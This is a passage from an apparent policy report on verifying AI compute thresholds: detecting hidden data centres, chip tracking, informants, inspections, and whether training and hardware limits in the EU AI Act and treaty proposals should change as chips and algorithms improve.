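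Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. They expect less from monitoring network traffic, because most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground facility, but are no use for searching a country.

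### The evidence for the 10,000-chip floor

The figure of 10,000 is based on one study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

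Four sites are too few to locate the detection floor precisely. A classifier that could find half of all such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. At about one kilowatt per H100, that is 3,200 to 10,000 chips. A 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs 3,250 chips, which is at the lower end of the range.

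An inspector would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres. A 1% error rate across a million other buildings would produce 10,000 false suspects. Even a correct identification would not show what the data centre was for. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

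Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study. It shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but does not rule it out below that. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research does not describe.

Public researchers have so far located only a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research, then studies permits and company disclosures (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites it has identified hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, but Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some data centres are too obscure for it to find and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold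 a lot of computing power.

All these results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government did try, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart, who assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, think a search may find data centres with more than about 50,000 chips. For a treaty between rivals, 50,000 is the more prudent figure.

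### Comparing the floor with the thresholds

The next table shows how long a site of each size would take to reach a threshold, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
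| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s reaches 10^25 operations in about a month. A developer could therefore break a ban at that level, such as the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, in a building too small for satellites to identify reliably. Scher and colleagues propose a ban at 10^24, which a developer could break in a month with only 1,000 H100s.

A ban at 10^26 FLOP would be easier to enforce. The run would take almost ten months on 10,000 H100s, which gives inspectors time to learn about it in other ways. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,500 H100s. Inspectors could detect that many if the smallest stock they can detect is 10,000, but not if it is 50,000. A site with 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

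Searching for buildings works best for the bans at 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose. A site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that total, and one with 50,000 would need about 19 months. Smaller sites can cross a lower threshold in the same time, so a treaty that sets one can rely less on satellites.

### Why better chips weaken the search

Satellites and electricity records reveal heat and power, so the floor is about 10 MW, whatever chips the site contains. The conversion into H100s is approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten assume one kilowatt per H100, including its share of the server, while Scher and Thiergart assume 1.2 to 1.3, which would put about 8,000 H100s in a 10 MW site. With more efficient chips, a 10 MW site would have more computing speed.

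| Speed per watt, compared with the H100 | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| Twice | 20,000 | 15 days | 146 days |
| Four times | 40,000 | 7 days | 73 days |
| Eight times | 80,000 | 4 days | 37 days |

With chips four times as efficient as the H100, a 10 MW site could cross even the 10^26 threshold in less than three months. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that speed per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, which would make chips four times as efficient in three years. That is probably too fast for 16-bit training. Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed per chip grew only 1.36-fold a year, so speed per watt could grow 1.6-fold only if new chips used less power than old ones. At 1.3-fold a year, a fourfold gain would take a little over five years.

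Google's data centre in Omaha shows the same trend at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW and will have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Each 10 MW would then support about 22,900 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400. A fixed power limit could therefore miss 2.7 times as much computing power as it could about two years earlier.

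A secret developer benefits from the falling number of chips needed only by obtaining newer chips, so a regime that prevents those chips from going missing also prevents hidden sites from becoming harder to find.

### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on chips and search for data centres only as a supplement, partly because a prohibited run may not need a large data centre. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several sites, and better distributed training would let smaller clusters contribute to the same run. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide it.

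Searching for data centres also turns up many that aren't used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to non-AI work. Some of these sites run classified government systems, which no government would want foreign inspectors to enter.

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, by Scher and Thiergart's count, and other parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and that ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count components at several of these points and compare the totals.

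The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists control over the movement of AI hardware as a way to monitor developers. This approach has the advantage of not depending on the size of a hidden site. A register that follows every chip from the factory would reveal 300 missing chips as surely as 30,000 if its records were accurate enough. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking to keep working as thresholds fall, although a violator who needs fewer chips could divert them more easily, for example during transport. They consider a secret chip factory infeasible today.

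Tracking does not cover chips sold before it began. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the number of high-performance AI chips in the world was in the low millions. The stock is now about 20 million H100-equivalents. This unit differs from a count of chips, but each year without tracking has clearly added to the number that inspectors would have to find afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

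Old records can reveal some of this stock. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports of AI chips with what its declared data centres could use, and having banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Both checks work better for large discrepancies. In a country that imported hundreds of thousands of chips, a surplus of 3,250 could easily be a bookkeeping error.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if the Chinese government began diverting chips a year before a deal took effect, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate, and the group stresses that its model of covert projects is very uncertain. Of today's stock, that share would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. Even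 the lower figure is six times what a 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs.

### Informants

People can reveal a site that satellites would miss. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers, like chip tracking, could be effective even against relatively small clusters. Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible sources, and recommend legal protection, secure ways to report and financial rewards. They also suggest regular in-person interviews, since a government might stop its staff from contacting inspectors. As an example of rewards, they cite the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three informants revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, and they shared $83 million after a settlement of $415 million.

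An informant's usefulness does not depend on the size of the building, but the chance of having one depends on how many people know about the project and for how long. If each person has a probability q of reporting it in a given year, and n people know about it for t years, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

The table assumes that q is 1%. Nobody knows the true figure, and it surely varies between countries, so only the pattern is informative.

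| People who know | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 500 | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

A project with 500 people would be hard to keep secret for even six months, while one with 20 might stay secret for years. The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk. That is optimistic about detection, because a government that can frighten one employee into silence can probably frighten the others.

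A violator with fewer chips has to run them for longer, which leaves more time for someone to report the project. A run of 10^25 operations takes 3,250 H100s for 90 days or 400 for two years. The chance of a report would be the same in both cases if staff numbers fell in proportion to chips, but a project needs some researchers and engineers however few chips it has. The longer run therefore probably carries more risk of exposure, which partly offsets the advantage of using a smaller building that is easier to hide.

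There is little evidence about staff numbers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. A hidden cluster of a few thousand chips would need far fewer people, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect small sites to leave fewer traces. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the experts instead. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture, which is few enough for inspectors to check where many of them work.

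*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI spreads noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which could make those sources harder to recruit.

No single source has to be reliable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* observes that the verifier needs to succeed only once to expose a government cheating in secret. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of exposing a project would together have a 66% chance. Whether that deters a government depends on what it expects to gain and on the penalty if it is caught.

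### Inspections

A report from an informant still needs checking. An inspector inside a building can recognise a few hundred AI chips that can't be seen from above, so inspections work for a stock of any size once inspectors know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to choose where to send its nuclear inspectors, according to Wasil and colleagues.

Without such leads, whether inspections are practical depends on the number of candidate buildings. If one team could inspect one site a week, about 25 teams could visit 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in a year, but covering 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW would take about 575 teams. Even those teams would visit only known data centres, not the millions of ordinary buildings that could hold 100 H100s.

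Inspectors also have to look for undeclared chips at declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of a data centre, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the power a site uses with the power its declared chips should need. To notice 3,250 extra H100s at a 300 MW site, inspectors would have to predict its power use to within about 1%, which is difficult if the site has chips of different ages or many non-AI chips.

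Governments may not allow that much access. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that each additional check can expose strategically valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves more doubt about compliance. Inspectors would probably have to choose their visits carefully and negotiate over some of them, which takes time. If a report arrives two months into a 90-day run, they have one month left to get inside, compared with 22 months if the violator has only 400 H100s and needs two years to finish the run.

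## Should the training threshold change as chips improve?

Faster chips give no safety reason to raise a training threshold, because a given model trained with 10^25 operations has the same abilities whether its developer used 3,250 H100s or 804 Rubin GPUs. But they do give two practical reasons to raise it. More developers can reach the threshold, so a regulator has more reports to read, and someone can break a ban with a smaller hidden cluster. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

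### Three policies over two years

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 operations, chip speed grows 36% a year, and better algorithms mean that each year a developer needs a third as many operations to train a model of the same ability. After two years, chips are 1.85 times as fast and algorithms are nine times as efficient. A government could leave the threshold alone, raise it in line with chip speed, or lower it in line with algorithmic efficiency.

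The table starts from a 90-day training run on 3,250 chips as fast as an H100. The last column shows how capable a model a developer could train without crossing the threshold, measured by the number of operations it would have taken to train an equally capable model at the start.

| Policy | Threshold after two years | Chips needed to reach it | Ability below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^25 | 3,250 | 10^25 |
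| Fixed | 10^25 | 1,760 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Raised with chip speed | 1.85 × 10^25 | 3,250 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Lowered with algorithms | 1.1 × 10^24 | 195 | 10^25 |

If the threshold stays the same, the number of chips needed to cross it falls by a factor of 1.85 over two years, and the permitted ability rises ninefold. Raising the threshold in step with chip speed keeps the number of chips constant, but the permitted ability rises about 17-fold. Lowering it as algorithms improve keeps the permitted ability constant, but the number of chips falls about 17-fold. If a developer needs 804 Rubin GPUs to cross the threshold at the start, crossing the lowered threshold two years later takes only 48, fewer than NVIDIA puts in one rack.

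A ninefold rise on this measure nearly equals the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's of 10^26. In a little over two years, a developer under the fixed policy could use fewer than 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. The ninefold rise does not make a model nine times as useful or as dangerous.

The two 17s are the same number for a reason. If chips become h times as fast, algorithms become a times as efficient and the government multiplies the threshold by m, then

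- the number of chips changes by a factor of m / h
- the permitted ability changes by a factor of m × a

Dividing the change in permitted ability by the change in the number of chips gives a × h, which doesn't depend on m. In this example a × h is 9 × 1.85, or about 17, so the permitted ability per chip rises about 17-fold wherever the government sets the threshold. The threshold only determines how much of that increase comes from a smaller cluster and how much from a more capable model. An even split would require lowering the threshold to about 4.5 × 10^24. The number of chips would then fall about fourfold, and the permitted ability would rise about fourfold.

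### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses in explaining its proposed treaty. The institute adds that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend, though it gives no figure. The next table therefore also includes fivefold and tenfold rates, along with 25% a year, the earlier assumption for a treaty that restricts research. Chip speed is still assumed to grow 36% a year.

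| Algorithmic progress per year | Fixed: rise in ability | Raised with chip speed: rise in ability | Lowered with algorithms: chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 1,120 |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 17-fold | 195 |
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 46-fold | 70 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 185-fold | 18 |

The growth of chip speed matters much less. If it were 62% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's GPUs, the fixed threshold would take 1,240 chips after two years instead of 1,760, and raising the threshold with chip speed would increase the permitted ability 24-fold instead of 17-fold. The main uncertainty is therefore the rate of algorithmic progress, which is also harder to measure because there are no published specifications for algorithms as there are for chips. Erben and colleagues note that experiments on algorithmic efficiency at the scale of frontier models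 are too expensive for researchers to run, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

The best objection to lowering a threshold by formula is that governments that disagreed about the rate of progress would also disagree about which training runs were legal. After two years, a formula that assumed tenfold progress a year would set the threshold 11 times lower than one that assumed threefold progress.

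Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress gives only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. The risk from a model of a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how well society has prepared, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. For example, if models help companies fix security flaws before criminals exploit them, a level of ability that was dangerous one year may be tolerable a few years later. In that case, lowering the threshold at the full rate of algorithmic progress would be too strict. These factors can also get worse, so they do not support raising the threshold automatically.

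### Do faster chips make the threshold riskier?

Heim and Koessler distinguish better algorithms, which change what a developer can achieve with 10^25 operations, from cheaper and faster hardware, which changes only who can afford them. If a regulator raises the threshold because hardware has improved, fewer companies have to report and the regulator has less work, but the models no longer covered are as risky as before. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might reasonably do this, provided it recognises that society is taking on more risk as a result.

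One objection is that total risk grows with the number of developers, even if each model is no more dangerous than before. Suppose each developer above the threshold had a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident per year would be about 10% with ten developers and about 39% with 50. The 1% is invented, but the same pattern holds for any rate above zero. So hardware progress does increase risk by bringing more developers above the threshold, contrary to the simplest version of the argument. That still isn't a safety reason to raise the threshold, because the added risk comes from the developers a higher threshold would exempt.

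Heim and Koessler think that algorithmic progress can also support changing the threshold in either direction. It makes a model trained at the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it also brings any given ability within reach of start-ups and universities, so a lower threshold would put reporting duties on many organisations with little money to meet them. A regulator has to decide whether it is more concerned about missing dangerous models or about burdening the developers of harmless ones.

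### What EU law asks of the Commission

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might call for an amendment. The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, a procedure for amending non-essential parts of an EU law without passing a new one. The article does not specify whether either development should raise or lower the threshold.

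Heim and Koessler call the mention of hardware efficiency ambiguous and suspect a misunderstanding, because better hardware does not change the risk from a model at the threshold. They also criticise the article for leaving out improved understanding of which models are dangerous and changes in society's ability to cope with them, both of which are relevant to risk.

The wording is easier to defend if the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day. The Act defines "high impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that this refers to a changing group of models, since the legislators would otherwise have named a date. Faster chips help developers do larger training runs, so the threshold has to rise to keep identifying the leading group. On this reading, hardware efficiency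 is a legitimate reason to raise the threshold, though the size of the largest training runs would be a more direct one.

The Commission has so far kept the threshold at 10^25, the figure in the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on reporting by the news service MLex, says that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among those priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that EU governments and experts had urged an update.

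### Would indexing to chips reduce the paperwork?

Raising a threshold in line with chip speed would do little to limit a regulator's workload. A threshold of 10^25 that rises 36% a year would take about seven and a half years to reach 10^26, while the compute of notable training runs grows tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth to developers using more chips rather than better ones, and an index based on chip speed would not account for that larger cause.

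One study recommends aiming the EU's threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it regularly in step with training compute. If the Commission reviewed the threshold every six months, it would need to allow for training compute roughly doubling before the next review. The study also suggests publishing a projected range for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and the rules could otherwise change during a developer's run.

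The best objection to this plan is that abilities once limited to leading models spread to models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept that this will happen but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would cover many old models that have caused no trouble. They would rather use other legal tools, and the Commission can already designate a model below the threshold. The plan also assumes that training compute keeps growing faster than algorithms improve. That holds at threefold algorithmic progress, but if the faster trend that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mentions turned out to be tenfold, abilities would spread to small training runs faster than large runs grew. Erben and colleagues identify this as a way their approach could fail.

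### How many models each rule would cover

The most detailed comparison of fixed and moving thresholds is by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the total computing power available for AI, assumed 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. They then counted how many models would exceed a fixed number of operations, and how many would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

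The table gives their median forecasts. Their forecasts are cumulative for the fixed thresholds but annual for the moving threshold. To make them comparable, the rows for new models above 10^25 and 10^26 show each year's median total minus the previous year's.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| New models above 10^25 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
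| Total above 10^26 by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models above 10^26 | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

In 2028, the EU's fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models as a moving threshold, 48 against 15. Comparing the 15 with the total of 165 models above the EU's threshold would exaggerate the difference, because that total includes every model since the first to cross it. The ratio of new models is still growing, however, and a regulator also has duties towards older models that people still use. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would cut the total from about 77 models to 24, but the total would exceed 77 again by 2028.

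These forecasts are uncertain, with Kumar and Manning giving a 90% range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. When they applied their method to 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges. That is encouraging, but they had also used data from those years to build the method. The medians are probably too low, because their source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, omits many less prominent ones. The counts also differ from the number of models the EU would regulate, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe, and some companies that modify another developer's model may take on duties of their own.

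A second forecast agrees closely for the near future. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent. Epoch AI's range for 2027 runs from about 10 models, if investment stalls, to 80, if it booms and spreads among more developers.

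Epoch AI is less certain than Kumar and Manning that a moving threshold would keep the workload steady. It forecasts that 11 notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, but its estimate ranges from 3 in the pessimistic scenario to 56 in the optimistic one. A moving threshold removes the effect of overall growth in compute, but it can't control how many companies compete near the frontier.

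### Thresholds that move by themselves

A regulator can change the threshold by decision, as the EU chose to do, or write a rule that changes it automatically. Such a rule might cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator looks up the largest existing model, sets the threshold from it, and keeps that threshold for three months.

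An automatic rule needs no new legislation or negotiation, but Erben and colleagues list several problems with it. A developer may not know, when planning a model, whether the rule will cover it. If the threshold were recalculated every three months and training runs took two to six months, many developers would start under one threshold and finish under another, unless the law applied the value from the day training began. A leading company could also reveal a huge training run just before the next calculation, raising the threshold enough to exempt its own smaller models. Such a threshold also doesn't account for better algorithms, which make the models below it more capable each year.

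*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes a stronger case for automatic adjustment. It argues that fixed numbers work when the thing they measure is stable. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes from year to year. The relationship between compute and ability changes quickly, so any fixed number will soon be too high or too low, and a regulator who keeps correcting it will lose credibility. Governments already use relative measures for things that change. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, and the United States adjusts some consumer-credit thresholds each year for inflation.

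Hooker supports her claim about the changing relationship with cases where small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about training compute, because training a small model on a lot of text can take as many operations as training a large one on little.

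Her alternative is to examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures of risk, such as tests of specific dangerous abilities. Epoch AI expects 162 notable models in 2030, so this rule would select 8 to 16 of them, about as many as the other moving thresholds would. But the number depends heavily on which models the regulator ranks. If every slightly modified version of an existing model counted, the top 10% could contain thousands.

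A relative rule also selects the same share of models whether all of them are dangerous or none are. That is acceptable for learning what the newest models can do and keeping government evaluators in practice, but it is a serious fault if the purpose is to catch every model above some level of danger. Test results, unlike training compute, are also unavailable until a developer has trained the model, so Hooker's index would work best as a second stage, after a compute threshold has identified the models to test.

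### Why a treaty is different

A threshold that rises with the largest training runs is a sensible choice for a reporting law. A fixed threshold could bring in more and more reports on unremarkable models, leaving the regulator less time for the important ones. If the regulator sets the rising threshold too high, it can still designate the models it missed.

Under a ban, raising the threshold permits models that were previously illegal. If a treaty tied its limit to the compute of leading models, which grows four- to fivefold a year, a limit of 10^25 would rise to 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. Reaching it would take 28,000 to 44,000 chips, which inspectors could detect much more easily than 3,250. But if algorithms also improved threefold a year, the permitted ability would rise 144- to 225-fold, so the treaty would restrain very little. If the ban instead stopped all runs larger than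 today's, the largest legal run would stop growing, and a threshold tied to it would in effect be fixed.

Tying the limit to chip speed would loosen it more slowly. If chips got 36% faster each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would rise to about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP after ten years, even if algorithms did not improve.

Raising the limit as chips improve does not help inspectors find secret projects. Supporters of such an index can argue that a ban is worthless if nobody can detect violations, so the limit should stay at a level that takes a detectable number of chips. But a secret project with 1,760 of the newer chips is just as hard to find after the limit rises, and the only change is that its 90-day run of 10^25 operations becomes legal. Someone who wants to train a much larger model needs the same number of chips under either limit, so a lower limit does not make the most dangerous violations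 any easier to hide.

The case for raising the limit is also weaker if the treaty controls new hardware. A violator limited to H100s hidden before tracking began would still need 3,250 of them to reach 10^25, however fast newer chips became. Lowering the limit ninefold, to match two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, would then reduce the number needed to about 360 H100s, instead of 195 newer chips.

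The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose a low limit even though it is hard to monitor. It acknowledges that 100,000 chips performing 10^26 operations are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips performing 10^24, and that groups as small as its registration threshold of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It accepts this difficulty because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and a limit set too high could allow a catastrophe that lowering the limit later wouldn't undo.

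The institute also accounted for algorithmic progress. It expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after the proposal. If progress is threefold per year, a model trained with 10^24 operations would by then be as capable as one trained with 3 to 9 × 10^24 when the proposal was written. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall within that range, so a limit that looks far below them may permit models about as capable as they are by the time it applies.

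After that, the agreement would try to keep algorithms from improving instead of repeatedly lowering the limit. It would restrict research on new training methods, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could use only methods that existed before the agreement took effect. People could keep using older models, even those trained with more than 10^24 operations. This avoids the problem with old models that makes Erben and colleagues reluctant to lower the EU's threshold. If the restrictions held algorithmic progress to 25% a year, the ability a fixed limit permits would rise only 1.6-fold in two years. Secret research could still make the limit too high, and the institute describes relying on existing methods as a gamble.

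Negotiators could also allow for progress by setting the limit lower at the start. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements in how developers refine models after pre-training. A margin of that size would cover about ten years of improvements in training algorithms at 25% a year, just over two years at threefold a year, and one year at tenfold. During that time, governments could enforce a fixed limit without having to agree on the rate of progress every year. A margin is probably the better choice if research restrictions work. If they don't, the parties will have to lower the limit repeatedly.

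The strongest objection to a low limit is that each government would know its rival could break the ban with a few hundred chips, and might refuse to sign or might cheat because it expected the other side to. A limit of 10^25 that both can verify may prevent more of the dangerous training than a limit of 10^24 that neither believes the other will obey. That is a reason to start with a higher limit if better verification isn't available, but not to raise it every time a manufacturer releases a faster chip.

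## Would a limit on hardware last better than a limit on training compute?

A limit on computing speed adjusts automatically as chips improve, so nobody has to amend the law or treaty. But with each generation the limit also applies to smaller and more ordinary equipment. American export controls on computers had this problem in the 1990s, and the government repeatedly raised the thresholds in response.

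A hardware limit helps to enforce a training threshold by making a prohibited run slow on any group of chips that stays below it. If L is the limit in operations per second and U is the utilisation, a group just below the limit reaches a training threshold of C operations in

T = C / (L × U)

seconds, however fast the individual chips are. The table compares the hardware limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from treaty proposals with the one in President Biden's 2023 order, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

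| Rule | Limit (FLOP/s) | H100s | B200s | Rubin GPUs | Time to reach the matching training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, registration | 1.58 × 10^16 | 16 | 7 | Just under 4 | 10^24 in 5 years |
| Miotti, licence | 10^17 | 101 | 44 | 25 | 10^25 in 8 years |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 | 1,010 | 444 | 250 | 10^25 in 289 days |
| Miotti, prohibition | 10^19 | 10,100 | 4,440 | 2,500 | 10^27 in 8 years |
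| Aguirre, prohibition | 10^20 | 101,000 | 44,400 | 25,000 | 10^27 in 289 days |
| 2023 US order, reporting | 10^20 | 101,000 | 44,400 | 25,000 | 10^26 in 29 days |

Miotti and Aguirre propose the same training thresholds, but Aguirre allows a group of chips ten times as much computing speed. Chips at his limits would therefore finish a run in a tenth of the time, leaving inspectors much less time to act. Under his plan, someone with 1,000 H100s would not need a hardware licence, but could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in less than ten months, even though a run that size does need a licence.

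The prohibitions on hardware would soon affect real projects. The data centre that NVIDIA and Noetra plan in Japan, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, would have a peak speed of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is slightly above the threshold for Aguirre's prohibition and 11 times the threshold for Miotti's.

### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues put the speed of 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a 2026 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a definition that uses 15,840 trillion because it rounds the speed of each H100 up to 990 trillion.

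Seven B200s reach 15,750 trillion, just below the limit, and eight reach 18,000 trillion. NVIDIA's standard server holds eight chips, so the owner of one B200 server would have to register, but the owner of two H100 servers, whose 16 chips are exactly at the limit, would not. Scher and colleagues give other examples of what the rule would cover, including three H100 servers in the same building, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

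The draft also expresses the limit in total processing performance (speed multiplied by bit length). One H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, and 16 score 253,184 (253,440 with the rounded speed). A B200 scores 36,000, so the limit is again seven B200s.

The two measures give different limits for Rubin, which is disproportionately fast at 8 bits. The first measure allows three Rubin GPUs, and the second, applied to 8-bit speed, allows only one. The draft joins the two measures with "or" and does not specify which one decides. For training totals, it requires developers to count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Using the higher figure for hardware too would remove the ambiguity, but it would make the limit stricter for chips designed for low precision.

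In April 2026 MIRI announced a second condition, a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, because a developer might divide a training run among many small sites. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have that much memory. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so an owner of H200s would now have to register at fewer than 16 chips.

### How long could the 16-chip limit last?

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed is growing 36% a year. If that continues, a single chip will be 16 times as fast as an H100 about nine years after the H100's release, or around 2031. Every AI chip of that generation would then need to be registered, even if its owner had only one.

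The price of 16 H100-equivalents will fall too. Scher and colleagues put it at about $500,000 in 2025. If speed per dollar rises 1.35-fold a year, the same speed will cost about $110,000 in 2030 and $25,000 in 2035. They chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that much hardware and nobody could cross the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. That reason gets weaker every year, and pressure to raise the limit will probably grow as it affects more people.

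A limit on speed adjusts for faster chips, but neither it nor a fixed training threshold adjusts for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the size of the clusters that inspectors must monitor would also have to fall threefold a year to keep the same check on what people can train. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring undesirable even if it were possible, which is one reason they want restrictions on research.

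They accept that the limit might still have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which would allow three B200s or one Rubin GPU. They are much less sure that inspectors could enforce a limit that low, since they already expect finding groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult.

Under their draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limit at once if delay would create a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either government could block a permanent increase or decrease. This protects the limit against commercial pressure in one country, but it also means an emergency reduction could lapse because one government objected.

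### The cluster limit in the 2023 American order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, set a limit of 10^20 operations per second, above which the owner of a computing cluster had to report it. The number of chips this allowed depended heavily on precision:

- An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the limit equals about 101,000 H100s.
- At 8 bits the H100 is twice as fast, so the limit equals about 50,500.
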